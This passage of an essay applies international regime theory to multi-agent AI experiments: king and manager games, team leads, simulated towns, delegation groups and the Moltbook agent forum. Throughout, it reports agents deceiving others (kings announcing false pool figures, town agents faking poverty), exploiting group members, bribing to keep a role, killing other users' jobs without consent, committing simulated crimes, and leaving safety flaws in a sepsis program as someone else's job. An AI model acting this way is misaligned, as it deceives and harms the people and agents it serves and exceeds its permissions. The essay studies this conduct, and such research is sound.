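GPT-4o was the main exception, and GPT-5 groups did well under a boss but not under a king. Borah also tested five other models, and groups of each survived every run of the equal version. A boss reduced their survival by an average of 12%, while the two kinds of king reduced it by 68% and 88%. But Gemini-3.1-Flash groups survived every run under an ordinary king, and DeepSeek-V3.2 groups survived 60% of runs under either kind. The word "king" does not seem to have prompted the greed, since the results hardly changed when Borah gave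 GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini agents neutral labels.

The $30 limit made a large difference. Across the six models in the table, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. With GPT-5, it lasted 12 rounds under a boss and 3.8 under a king. The limit required the boss to leave something in the pool, but not to be more generous.

Lying made less difference to survival. Kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually too low, which gave peasants a reason to take less. The pool did not collapse detectably sooner than under an ordinary king, but the king's average share of what the peasants left in the pool rose from 56% to 65%. Like the dishonest host in the simulated town, the king used its control of information to benefit itself at the others' expense.

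### A selfish king has reason to hold back

The theory would not predict these collapses under a far-sighted king, even a selfish one. Suppose the peasants take $12 each, leaving $84. A king that takes all of it earns 28 and then nothing more. A king that takes $24 leaves $60, which doubles back to $120. It earns 23 in total, 8 from what it took and 15 from what it left, and can do the same in the next round. If it does this for eleven rounds and takes everything in the twelfth and last, it earns 281. In Olson's terms, the king has a large enough stake in the pool to preserve it without help, as long as the peasants don't take too much first.

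GPT-4o kings came close to this strategy. They took around $15 in the rounds before the last and around $75 in the last round, explaining that sustainability no longer mattered. GPT-4o Mini kings took 96% of what remained, and the pool lasted one round. Yet when Borah asked the six models, as a separate question, to choose between taking everything at once and harvesting sustainably for a higher total, each chose sustainable harvesting at least 92% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that giving these models unlimited power is dangerous, but weaker evidence against a theory that assumes a hegemon acts on its long-term interests.

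Peasants sometimes took too much as well. With o4-mini, they took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in every round. So did the peasants in the Gemini-3.1-Flash groups, but their king exceeded that share in only one of twelve rounds, and the pool survived. This king acted much as Kindleberger thought a stabiliser should, by bearing more than its share of the burden of keeping the system going.

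Borah's kings could not make promises, punish peasants or set limits for them, and were not instructed to look after the pool. The game therefore tests a predatory hegemon, which takes from a group without governing it. The strong states in Gilpin's and Krasner's accounts also served themselves, but largely through rules that the other states followed.

### Leaders that can punish or persuade

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a hegemon that enforces rules. In each of 20 rounds, five agents could each contribute up to 20 tokens to a shared pot, which grew by 60% and was then divided equally. One agent, the manager, saw what each of the others had contributed. It could spend up to ten of its own tokens on penalties, each of which removed three tokens from the offender, and up to ten on rewards.

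A worker gets back 0.32 for each token it contributes, so it gains 13.6 by keeping all 20. The manager can cancel that gain by spending five tokens on penalties, which takes 15 from the worker. It can therefore deter two complete free riders in a round, but not three. The manager itself comes out ahead only if each token it spends raises later contributions by more than 3.1 tokens.

Groups of Grok 3 agents contributed something 16% of the time without a manager and 100% of the time with one. Seyedin and colleagues credit the manager's power to punish, but most of the improvement may have come from talk, because only the groups with managers could talk in this comparison. In a separate comparison without any manager, letting agents talk raised Grok 3's rate from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen Plus agents contributed 62% of the time when they could talk but had no manager, and between 56% and 76% of the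 time with different kinds of manager.

Groups of different models provide better evidence, because their agents could talk both with and without a manager. With an elected manager, agents in every mix contributed at least 99% of the time. Without one, the rate fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen Plus, and barely changed in the one without it. In unmanaged groups that included both Qwen Plus and Grok 3, those two models drifted towards contributing nothing. Four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents could keep a single Qwen Plus agent cooperating without a manager, so an enforcer may be needed only when several members are inclined to free ride. Seyedin and colleagues ran each arrangement only five times, in June 2026.

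The power to punish also gave agents something to compete for. When the job of manager came with a salary, every model except GPT-4o offered private deals to win or keep the job, and three of those models made none without the salary. Voters in groups running on one model never removed a manager, and those in mixed groups did so in 4 of 48 elections.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested leaders that could only persuade. Eight agents harvested a shared stock of up to 100 units over six cycles. The leader published a non-binding harvesting policy and opened the discussion. In one set of runs with GPT-4o, 90% of groups lasted all six cycles when they had a permanent leader instructed to value the group's results as well as its own. No group lasted that long without a leader, or with a permanent leader instructed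 to outdo the rest.

The competitive leader harvested about 35 units a cycle, over five times the sustainable share, so it did much of the damage itself. Likewise, a restrained leader helps partly by taking little itself, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the leader's policy. Elections were useful mainly as protection against a bad leader. Voters usually preferred candidates who cared about the group, so elections produced a survival rate of 63%, which was better than the average for permanent leaders but worse than the best of them.

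The opposite pattern appears in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), where players decide how much to spend on the upkeep of a shared colony. Groups survived less often when their leader was more altruistic. The suggested explanation is that selfish leaders urged everyone else to contribute while protecting their own scores. A selfish leader in this game gains when others contribute, as a coercive hegemon does when it makes other states pay for order. In Faulkner and colleagues' game, a selfish leader could gain more directly by taking from the stock. A leader's selfishness can therefore help or harm the group, depending on how the leader can gain.

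### One agent for every user

One version of the shared computing cluster removed the conflict between agents by having a single coordinator serve every user. On Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, a team that could talk achieved 30%, and a team that could not talk achieved 7%. On Sonnet 5, the team that could not talk achieved 2%. Talking closed about two-fifths of the gap between the silent team and the coordinator on Opus 5, and a third on Sonnet 5.

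These figures come from 25 of the 77 scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues built. The other 52 involved a medical clinic, group orders and bookings, and a queue for adding code to a shared project. Teams that talked did worse on average than a coordinator in all four settings.

Inaction was part of the problem on the cluster. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%, with a similar decline among Sonnet 5 agents. In 96% of sixteen-agent episodes with GPT-5.6 Terra, no agent attempted an action in the final third of the night. Because every job started automatically, agents that did nothing let the budget go to jobs that would never finish. This waste was the factor most closely associated with the lower scores of larger teams.

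The opposite problem was that some agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Such an agent acts like a small coercive hegemon, imposing priorities that nobody agreed to. Episodes with this interference had higher totals, perhaps because even a crude ranking was better than letting every job run. But Paliskara and colleagues did not assign the interference at random, so it may not have caused the higher totals.

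### What a team lead added

Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead to the Claude teams on the cluster. The lead had no jobs of its own, and each user kept a separate agent. In one version, only the lead could make changes to jobs. In the other, it could only advise, but the users had told their agents to follow its decisions. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best possible value.

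Teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when the lead was also instructed to rank jobs strictly by value. The comparison somewhat favours the lead, because it was instructed to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was instructed only to do its best for everyone.

The advisory lead is the more interesting case for regime theory because it improved results without being able to force anyone to comply. Choosing which jobs to run first is largely a coordination problem, and one agent's recommendation can settle it. But the agents had been told to defer, and the best plan could be hard on some users. In the four researchers' case, it would leave nothing for Omar's routine tests or for Rosa, who could wait until Friday. Owners with more at stake might tell their agents to ignore the lead, and the lead could do little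 about it.

Simple procedures sometimes worked as well as a leader. In the code queue, four users each wanted a fix accepted before a release, but there wasn't enough capacity to test all four. Talking teams delivered 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while coordinators delivered 92% and 93%. The teams seldom handled the most valuable fixes first. With a lead, a known order of priority and an early decision to drop the last fix, both models reached 97%. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the lead once they knew the order, and Sonnet 5 agents did so once they were also told to drop the last fix. Someone still had to decide the order, but it did not have to be a dominant agent.

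Fitting an urgent patient into the fully booked clinic meant moving a routine appointment to another time. Each caller had a separate agent, and teams often gave urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information even if it came from another caller, and book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Coordinators without these instructions had reached 84.3% with Opus 5 and 74.2% with Sonnet 5.

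Putting one agent in charge made little difference in group orders and bookings. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes and let only a lead agent complete the order, Opus 5 teams honoured the user's special request 47.4% of the time, compared with 45.5% when the episodes were rerun without this change. Giving one agent more authority can solve a lack of direction, but the usual problem here was that an agent completed the order before reading its messages. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read them raised the rate to 73.1%.

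### When safety is nobody's job

Agents may neglect a common task even when their interests do not conflict. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) describes teams of nine Claude agents that all worked towards the same goals. One agent, the project manager, divided the work among eight coders, who each built one part. In one task, they wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while costing no more than $1,000 per patient.

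No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how far to sacrifice one for the other. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445.

Teams built programs that caught fewer cases than a single agent's programs did. The difference was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, notice that it was missing sick patients and try to fix it. Agents that did notice sometimes said fixing it was another agent's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have found it among bystanders who see someone in need of help.

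Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the average gap shrank from 24 percentage points to 4. They did not assign these behaviours at random, so the figures do not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours explained only 16% of a smaller gap.

The project manager was already at the centre of each team, which did not prevent the problem. Requiring coders to refer safety concerns to the manager, telling every coder to take responsibility, and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the safety of the whole program and the power to change any part of it, worked better. Across the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. A written safety specification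 raised it by 15 points, and the two together by 32.

With Opus 4.7, the safety lead added only 23 of the 36 points needed to match a single agent. On the news recommender, naming a lead made no clear difference without the written specification, but the two together closed about two-thirds of the gap.

Kindleberger's account of the 1930s also describes a system that nobody looked after, but in that case Britain was unable to look after it and the United States was unwilling. The agents writing the sepsis program had the means to fix it and nothing to gain by leaving it broken, but they mostly kept to their assigned tasks. A remedy based on theories of free riding would give one agent a larger stake in the result, but the remedy that worked was giving one agent the duty and the permission to act.

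### Which of these agents is a hegemon?

A hegemon in the original sense has its own interests and is stronger than the other members, but does not replace them or rule them by right. Few of the strong agents in these experiments fit this definition.

| Strong agent | Interests of its own | Power over the others | Closest match in the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borah's king | Yes | Can take everything they leave | Coercive hegemon, but without rules to impose |
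| Seyedin and colleagues' manager | Yes | Can penalise and reward them at its own expense | Benevolent hegemon that pays for enforcement |
| Faulkner and colleagues' leader | Yes, set by its instructions | Can propose a policy | Benevolent or coercive, depending on its instructions |
| Paliskara and colleagues' coordinator | No, it serves every user | There are no other agents | None |
| Their team lead with sole control | No jobs of its own | Decides and carries out every change | Central arbiter |
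| Their advisory lead | No jobs of its own | Can advise agents told to defer | Kindleberger's stabiliser, without a private stake |
| Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead | No, it shares the team's goals | Can change their work | Kindleberger's stabiliser, without a private stake |

The coordinator replaces the other agents, so it has none to lead and is not a hegemon. The users still want different things, but one agent weighs their claims and carries out the decision. This is more like several states merging into one than like Britain or the United States leading other states. The coordinator's 64% is a useful measure of how much the users lose by having separate agents, but it does not show that a strong agent among rivals would recover that loss.

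The results for kings and team leads are compatible because a lead's role is to direct a joint task, while a king can take from the group and need not do anything for it. The team leads and the safety lead give some support to Kindleberger's claim that someone must take responsibility. The code queue weakens his further claim that the responsible party must be a single powerful actor, since a known order of priority served the same purpose. Gilpin's warning that strong members serve themselves fits most of Borah's kings, though many of them took so much that they soon had nothing left to exploit.

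None of these experiments gave one user's agent more resources than its rivals and left it to win their cooperation. On the cluster, an experimenter could give Nadia's agent a private reserve of 20 million tokens, which it could lend to agents that accepted its order of priority and withhold from the rest. The experimenter could then withdraw the reserve halfway through the night and see whether the others kept to that order or went back to letting every job run. Keohane would expect them to keep to it if they could still monitor one another.

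## What kinds of order do self-governing AI populations reach?

The kings and team leads in earlier experiments held their positions from the start. Other researchers have put agents together without a leader, often for longer, and observed the arrangements the agents reached.

### From robbery to a single ruler

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government would live in a war of all against all, and would submit to a sovereign to escape it. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same sequence among nine agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each agent started with ten units of land and two of food, and ate one unit of food a day. It could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. An agent being robbed could resist, with better odds if it was stronger, or concede and become the robber's subordinate in return for protection.

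All four baseline runs ended with every agent under one ruler. Across 85 runs with various settings, after a single ruler emerged, robbery fell from 39% to 4% of actions, farming rose from 48% to 74%, and trade rose from 13% to 23%.

The rules of the simulation made this ending likely. Submission was permanent, and a ruler who submitted to another brought all its subordinates along, so groups could merge but never split. Eight submissions were enough to put nine agents under one ruler. Subordinates also had no right to resist when a superior robbed them, which accounts for some of the later calm. The early violence may have come from the agents' desire for status, which their instructions gave them, and from the high setting for covetousness that many of them had. Hunger does not explain it, because ten units of land yielded an average of five units of food a day, five times what an agent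 ate.

Memory affected how quickly a ruler emerged. Agents that remembered only one day took more than 90 days on average to unite under one ruler, compared with 21 days in a baseline run. Dai and colleagues suggest that agents with longer memories saw sooner that they would keep losing fights.

These agents left anarchy instead of building a regime within it, because a ruler whom everyone obeys is a central arbiter. They had little alternative, since the simulation gave them no way to agree as equals on a rule against robbery.

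### Five towns with the same laws

Emergence World, the simulated town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues later rebuilt, did have such a procedure. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared five towns of ten agents over 15 days. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned mainly by presenting their achievements and winning one another's votes.

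Any agent could propose a law at the town hall. If 70% of all agents supported it, an administrator program carried it out. The administrator could amend the constitution, add a tool, create a new agent or remove an existing one. Theft, violence and arson were illegal according to the agents' instructions, but the software neither prevented nor punished them. The same instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore an agent's influence, which gave agents a reason to break the law.

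The crime counts in the table come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the developer's own summary of the study.

| Town | Crimes | Lawmaking | Survivors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour; 32 new constitutional articles | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Moderate voting, with some dissent; 12 new articles | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | Frequent voting, often near deadlock; 15 new articles | 3 |
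| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Few proposals; no new articles | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | Some proposals but no votes; no new articles | 0, within seven days |

Akkil and colleagues ran each kind of town several times but published figures for only one representative run of each. They found that the broad outcome was consistent across runs but the numbers varied, sometimes widely, as in the rebuilt town. The counts are also uncertain because their own breakdown of the mixed town lists 237 violations instead of 352. The table is therefore better evidence of which outcomes can occur together than of how the models rank.

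### Low crime, survival and working government came apart

The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but all its agents died because they did not do what they needed to do to survive. It would have ranked among the most orderly towns if only violations were counted.

High crime did not always destroy a town. The Gemini and Grok towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day while they lasted, but every Gemini agent survived and every Grok agent died. The Gemini town, where agents were still committing crimes when the run ended, is the clearest example of lasting conflict.

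The Gemini town's agents also kept making laws throughout. They could have voted to remove the worst offenders, a much smaller sacrifice for the voters than the paid punishments in earlier experiments. But they never removed anyone, since all ten agents were still there at the end and no town had created a new one. Removal took seven votes out of ten, so four offenders acting together could have blocked it. Agents elsewhere in the study did use this power. Emergence AI reports that one agent, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal after relations and government had broken down.

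The Claude town came closest to a stable regime. On the first day its agents adopted twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. All ten agents survived, and they kept passing laws until the end.

Even so, it is hard to tell how much the laws mattered. The Claude agents committed no crimes from the start, so their laws cannot have reduced crime. Akkil and colleagues counted new constitutional articles but did not measure whether agents obeyed them. The 98% approval rate also suggests agents seldom weighed proposals critically, although they were instructed not to vote for everything.

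The same agents lied more than those in any other town. Some told others that they had no credits and would soon shut down, although the town's records showed that they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such claims in the Claude town, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. These totals exaggerate the difference because a claim made to five agents counted five times. The Grok town also lasted only about four days, so its daily rate was close to the Claude town's.

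This pattern fits the earlier prediction that agents will follow rules about visible acts better than rules about hidden ones. The victim and anyone nearby could identify a thief, whereas agents saw only a rough range for one another's credits. But lying about money may also have seemed less serious than theft or arson, so visibility may not explain the pattern.

### Agents in mixed company

Some models behaved differently when they shared a town with others. The table shows the percentage of agents' actions that broke the explicit bans.

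| Model | In a town of its own | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that agents adjust to the norms of the population around them. Their main example is Kade, an agent that ran on Claude in both towns. In the Claude town, Kade broke no bans in 1,826 actions. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora burned Kade's home twice and the public library twice. Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions there came on the tenth day, when it threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice.

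All three were aimed at the agent that had harmed Kade, so they look more like direct reciprocity than the adoption of a local norm. They also fit Wendt's argument that actors learn from experience whom to treat as an enemy. If Kade had stolen from agents that had not harmed it, that would be better evidence of drift.

The fall in Grok's rate is larger but harder to interpret. Grok agents filled all ten roles in their own town but only three in the mixed one, so the two averages cover different sets of roles. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent played the Anchor, who was told to manufacture conflict. Giving the most combative roles to other models would lower Grok's average even if mixing the models had no effect on how Grok agents behaved. A fairer test would compare the same three roles in both towns.

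Roles do not fully explain the agents' conduct, since the same instructions can evidently lead to very different behavior. Kade committed violations in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok in the Grok town, about fifty times its rate when it ran on Claude in the mixed town. Anchor committed most of the crimes in the rebuilt Grok town but only three in the mixed town, where it ran on Gemini.

As in the rebuilt town, a few agents did most of the harm. In Akkil and colleagues' breakdown of violations in the mixed town, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237.

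Each of these towns had one constitution and one town hall, so none could easily have developed several competing orders. An experiment can show whether agents prefer many small orders to one large one only if they can move between groups.

### Why a leader may behave better in a smaller group

In *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026), each agent can act alone or join a group under a centre, a self-interested agent that makes decisions for the members. Larger groups save their members more money, but their centres have less reason to treat each member well.

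Running a group costs κ per round, however many members it has. A group of m agents, including the centre, splits this equally, so each pays κ/m. An agent on its own pays the whole κ. Every member except the centre also loses ℓ per round from giving up control. Joining an honest group is worthwhile if

κ/m + ℓ ≤ κ, or m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ).

With κ = 1 and ℓ = 0.6, m must be at least 2.5, so the smallest worthwhile group has three agents. In a group of two, the member would bear 0.5 and lose another 0.6, for a total of 1.1, which is worse than bearing 1 alone.

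The centre can also exploit a member by taking d from it each round. Members commit themselves for L rounds, so an exploited member cannot leave until those rounds are over. If it then leaves for good, the centre's own share of the cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1). The difference is

κ/[m(m − 1)].

This loss shrinks quickly as groups grow. When the centre loses one member, the loss is 0.167 per round in a group of three, but only 0.018 in a group of eight.

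Let δ again be the chance that each round is followed by another. Exploiting one member for L rounds gains the centre d(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ). The higher cost begins after those rounds and is worth δᴸκ/[m(m − 1)(1 − δ)] in total. A selfish centre therefore does at least as well by being honest if

m(m − 1) ≤ κδᴸ/[d(1 − δᴸ)].

With d = 0.4, δ = 0.99 and L = 5, the right-hand side is about 48.5. A group of seven meets the condition, since 7 × 6 = 42, but a group of eight does not, since 8 × 7 = 56. The centre gains 1.96 by exploiting one member, and when that member leaves, it loses 2.26 in a group of seven and 1.70 in a group of eight.

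Groups of three to seven are therefore viable, meaning that members gain by joining and the centre has reason to be honest. Four groups of seven hold only 28 agents, so putting all 30 agents in viable groups requires at least five centres. The result would be a polycentric order. It would not be a regime complex, because no agent belongs to two groups at once.

In the model, having one leader for everybody also has a weakness. A group of 30 would have the lowest cost per member, but its leader would lose almost nothing when one member left. Members could protect themselves from the leader by leaving together or relying on an outside check, but the model includes neither.

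Shorter commitments would allow larger honest groups. If members could leave after every round, the size limit would rise from seven to sixteen, and two centres would be enough for 30 agents. Owners who want to restrain a platform or a coordinating agent therefore have reason to avoid long contracts. Unreliable exit would have the opposite effect. If exploitation led to a lasting departure only half the time, perhaps because members failed to notice it, the limit would fall to five.

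### Groups that kept dissolving

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not claim that agents will settle into groups of viable size. They tested what agents would do in ten simulations with 30 agents each, all on GPT-6 Luna, using the values above. Each simulation lasted 20 periods of five rounds. Five simulations began with all agents under one centre and five with all agents independent. The software made exploited members leave at the end of the period. Before each new choice of group, the option to rejoin became available to them with a probability of one half.

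Two or more viable groups coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods, and in at least eight periods of every simulation. But the groups did not last. Agents moved towards larger groups to save on costs, and some groups grew to fourteen members. Their centres then exploited members, the members left, and new groups formed. Agents that started under one centre spent only 25% of their time in viable groups, and those that started independent spent 29%.

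Centres took 92% of the total gain over acting alone when agents had started independent, and 104% when they had started under one centre. In the second case, the other members were worse off as a group than if they had never joined, because they lost more to exploitation than they saved in costs.

The threat of leaving was weaker in the simulations than in the mathematical model, because centres could attract newcomers or win back former members. In the model, a departed member was never replaced. Agents in the simulations also could not see how a centre had treated others, so a centre could exploit one member without harming its reputation among the rest. A useful next experiment would be to publish each centre's record. Keohane's theory implies that centres would then behave better, although the agents in CoopEval made poor use of such records.

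Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also put GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, in 1,988 of the situations in which Luna centres had decided whether to exploit their members. Sol began new exploitation in 42% of them and Luna in 32%. In groups of three to seven, the rates were 31% for Sol and 21% for Luna, so even centres of viable groups were often dishonest. The models volunteered to become centres at nearly the same rate, 99% for Sol and 97% for Luna, so an agent's willingness to lead is a poor guide to how it will treat its members.

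In 440 situations, Sol chose to exploit and Luna did not. Luna mostly cited the higher costs that would follow when members left, while Sol mostly cited the chance of replacing them. Under the simulation's rules, it was reasonable for Sol to expect replacements, which suggests that a more capable agent may exploit more because it sees that the threat of leaving is weak. But the agents' explanations may not reflect what caused their choices. Sol also responded to histories created by Luna agents and never experienced the results of its own choices, so a population of Sol agents might behave differently.

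### An open network of AI agents

In all these experiments, researchers chose the agents and the rules. Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a less controlled case. Thousands of people have connected their own agents to it, mostly using OpenClaw. The agents post, comment, vote on one another's contributions and set up communities. They also regularly fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follow it.

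Within days, Moltbook agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. If the agents had done this on their own, it would have been striking evidence that they can create shared beliefs and norms.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents' own conduct from their owners'. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, and prompting by hand should make those intervals irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their mean, and treated a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced.

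None of the six viral themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four, including Crustafarianism and claims of consciousness, showed signs of human origin. A fifth, the habit of referring to "my human", came from Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

Timing is an uncertain guide, however. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting accounts, many of which acted more than once a minute. No person could type that fast, so a program must have produced most of this activity. They also report that Moltbook shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, during the two weeks that Li studied. An agent that posted at every check, with ten gaps of four hours and then ninety of half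 an hour, would have a ratio of about 1.24, so Li's method would label it human-influenced even if no person had intervened.

Li has other evidence that people were involved. After a security breach, Moltbook shut down for 44 hours and made every account log in again. Accounts with irregular timing returned first, which makes sense if their owners were watching closely. Owners can also shape an agent without prompting each post. They write the files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some leave their agents more freedom than others (*When Agents Talk*, 2026).

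Nobody knows how many independent owners Moltbook's agents have. Li cites security researchers who found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found about 107,000 accounts on the social network X linked to Moltbook agents, nearly all with one agent each. The two counts cover different sets of agents, and one person can open many X accounts. If a few people ran most of the agents, apparent agreement among thousands of them might reflect the wishes of those few people.

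### Did Moltbook's agents enforce norms?

The best evidence for norms among the agents is that they sometimes objected to one another's conduct. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) found instructions to act in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. These posts drew a larger share of warnings than the others. *MoltNet* (2026) examines reactions to a spam-like protocol that had taken over some communities, and reports complaints in 30 of 60 other communities that discussed it.

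Such rebukes matter in Oran Young's account of regimes. But Manik and Wang identified both instructions and warnings by keywords, such as "run" for an instruction and "risky" for a warning, so a reply that only discussed the risks of running a program could count as enforcement. They also could not tell whether the warnings stopped anyone from following an instruction, or whether an owner had told an agent to give them.

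Agents on Moltbook rarely downvoted one another, though downvoting was the simplest sanction available to them. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 6.7 million comments from the platform's first 40 days and found 1,084 downvotes, about one for every 6,200 comments. Upvotes were also uncommon, and 97.3% of comments received none.

A lack of instructions, more than a lack of opinions, may explain why these agents seldom voted. The file they worked through included an instruction to comment but, at first, no step for voting. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until Moltbook made upvoting an explicit step. If agents vote when instructed to and seldom otherwise, their votes are weak evidence that they have norms of their own.

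Moltbook also offered poor conditions for direct reciprocity. When one agent had commented on another's posts, the other reciprocated in only 3.3% of cases, compared with 22% to 60% on human networks. By early March, about 93% of agents with at least five recorded actions had been silent for more than two days. Institutionalists would expect little reciprocity under these conditions, but the agents also had little to gain from cooperating or to lose from being cheated, so Moltbook is a weak test of their theory.

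### The platform as rule-maker

Changes to Moltbook's own rules often had much clearer effects. On 8 February, the platform limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. No norm that agents proposed led to a comparable change.

The effect of a ban on cryptocurrency promotion is less clear. In the main community, such posts fell by 83%, from about 24,000 a day to 4,200. But posting of all kinds fell sharply too, so cryptocurrency's share dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Later that month, Moltbook began making agents solve a mathematical puzzle before their posts became public, and relaxed its rules about following other agents. Spam's share of posts nearly doubled, and cryptocurrency's share of the main community rose to 53.1%. The platform could set firm limits on agents' activity but could not always control what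 they wrote.

Moltbook has thousands of communities, but neither of two studies shows that they have developed into separate orders, each with its own rules. *MoltNet* finds recurring forms of post that differ from one community to another. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified the topics of 863 communities and found that only twelve had a clear focus. Even the chess community posted about a wide range of topics other than chess. These findings are compatible, because a community can have its own style of posting without having its own subject.

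Studies over longer periods have not made separate orders look more likely. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which covers Moltbook up to the end of July, finds that its communities are more alike than Reddit's and that the link between a community's identity and what its members post has steadily weakened. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers the first eight months and reports many of the statistical patterns found in human communities. Such patterns can arise without shared rules. For example, copies of one Claude model chose the same name for their work.

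Ruan found that Moltbook had no institution through which its agents could turn their emerging norms into rules for the network. Meta bought the platform in March 2026, which gave one company the power to make such rules. The agents may still develop norms about how to talk to one another, but Meta can change the instructions they follow or remove them from the network. In those matters the agents have a central arbiter, even though each answers to a different person.

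## Are AI agents enough like states for the theory to apply?

Unlike any state, every agent on Moltbook has an owner who can switch it off and a platform that can ban it. Regime theorists were explaining the behavior of fewer than 200 governments, which outlast most of their agreements, deal with one another over months or years, and pursue their own interests. AI agents can differ in each of these ways, and each difference changes a separate prediction of the theory.

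### More actors and faster dealings

The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, and almost any two of them can expect to deal with each other again. A million AI agents form about 500 billion pairs. An agent that makes 1,000 deals a day with partners chosen at random would wait about 1,000 days, on average, to meet a particular partner again. Reputation would therefore matter more among agents than among states, and direct reciprocity would matter less. This does not apply to agents that return every day to the same few partners, so how often partners change matters more than the size of the population.

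Counting agents can also exaggerate the number of parties to a rule. If ten companies run the million agents and each gives all its agents the same instructions, the rule needs the consent of only ten companies. Those companies would bargain much as a few large states do, and like states, they would worry about falling behind a rival.

Speed works in two directions. Agents that deal every minute have little reason to discount the next deal for being far off, but they can also cheat many times before anyone notices. Suppose a partner takes L rounds to detect defection and keeps cooperating until then. The defector gets T for L rounds and P in every later one, so steady cooperation is at least as good if

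R ≥ T(1 − δᴸ) + Pδᴸ, or δᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, δᴸ must be at least 1/2. At δ = 0.99, a breach can go undetected for at most 68 rounds. Governments that deal once a month could take more than five years to notice it. Agents that deal once a minute have 68 minutes, so an owner who reads the logs each morning would be too late. Fast agents therefore need automatic monitoring even for rules that states could keep with occasional inspections.

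### Goals that come from someone else

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), a test of language models' diplomatic preferences, lists reasons states break agreements, including diverging core interests, shifts in domestic coalitions and a belief that the benefits of a breach will outweigh the harms. For an AI agent, the closest thing to a change of government is a new instruction from its owner. In this respect the agent resembles a diplomat more than a state, because it bargains on someone else's behalf.

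An AI agent acts for its owner much as a diplomat acts for a state, but it has habits its owner did not choose. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that an agent's goals come from its training, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and its surroundings, and so never exactly match anyone else's goals. A rule that suits every owner could therefore fail because the agents neglect it. Agents might also keep a rule that their owners would gain by breaking. Predicting what agents will do therefore requires knowing how the model behaves as well as what its owner stands to gain.

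Some groups of agents have no separate interests. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a planner, executors and a reviewer all working on one program. They do not count such a team as a society, because no member has an objective it could pursue against the others. Regime theory also explains little about these teams, though they can still fail through neglect or poor coordination.

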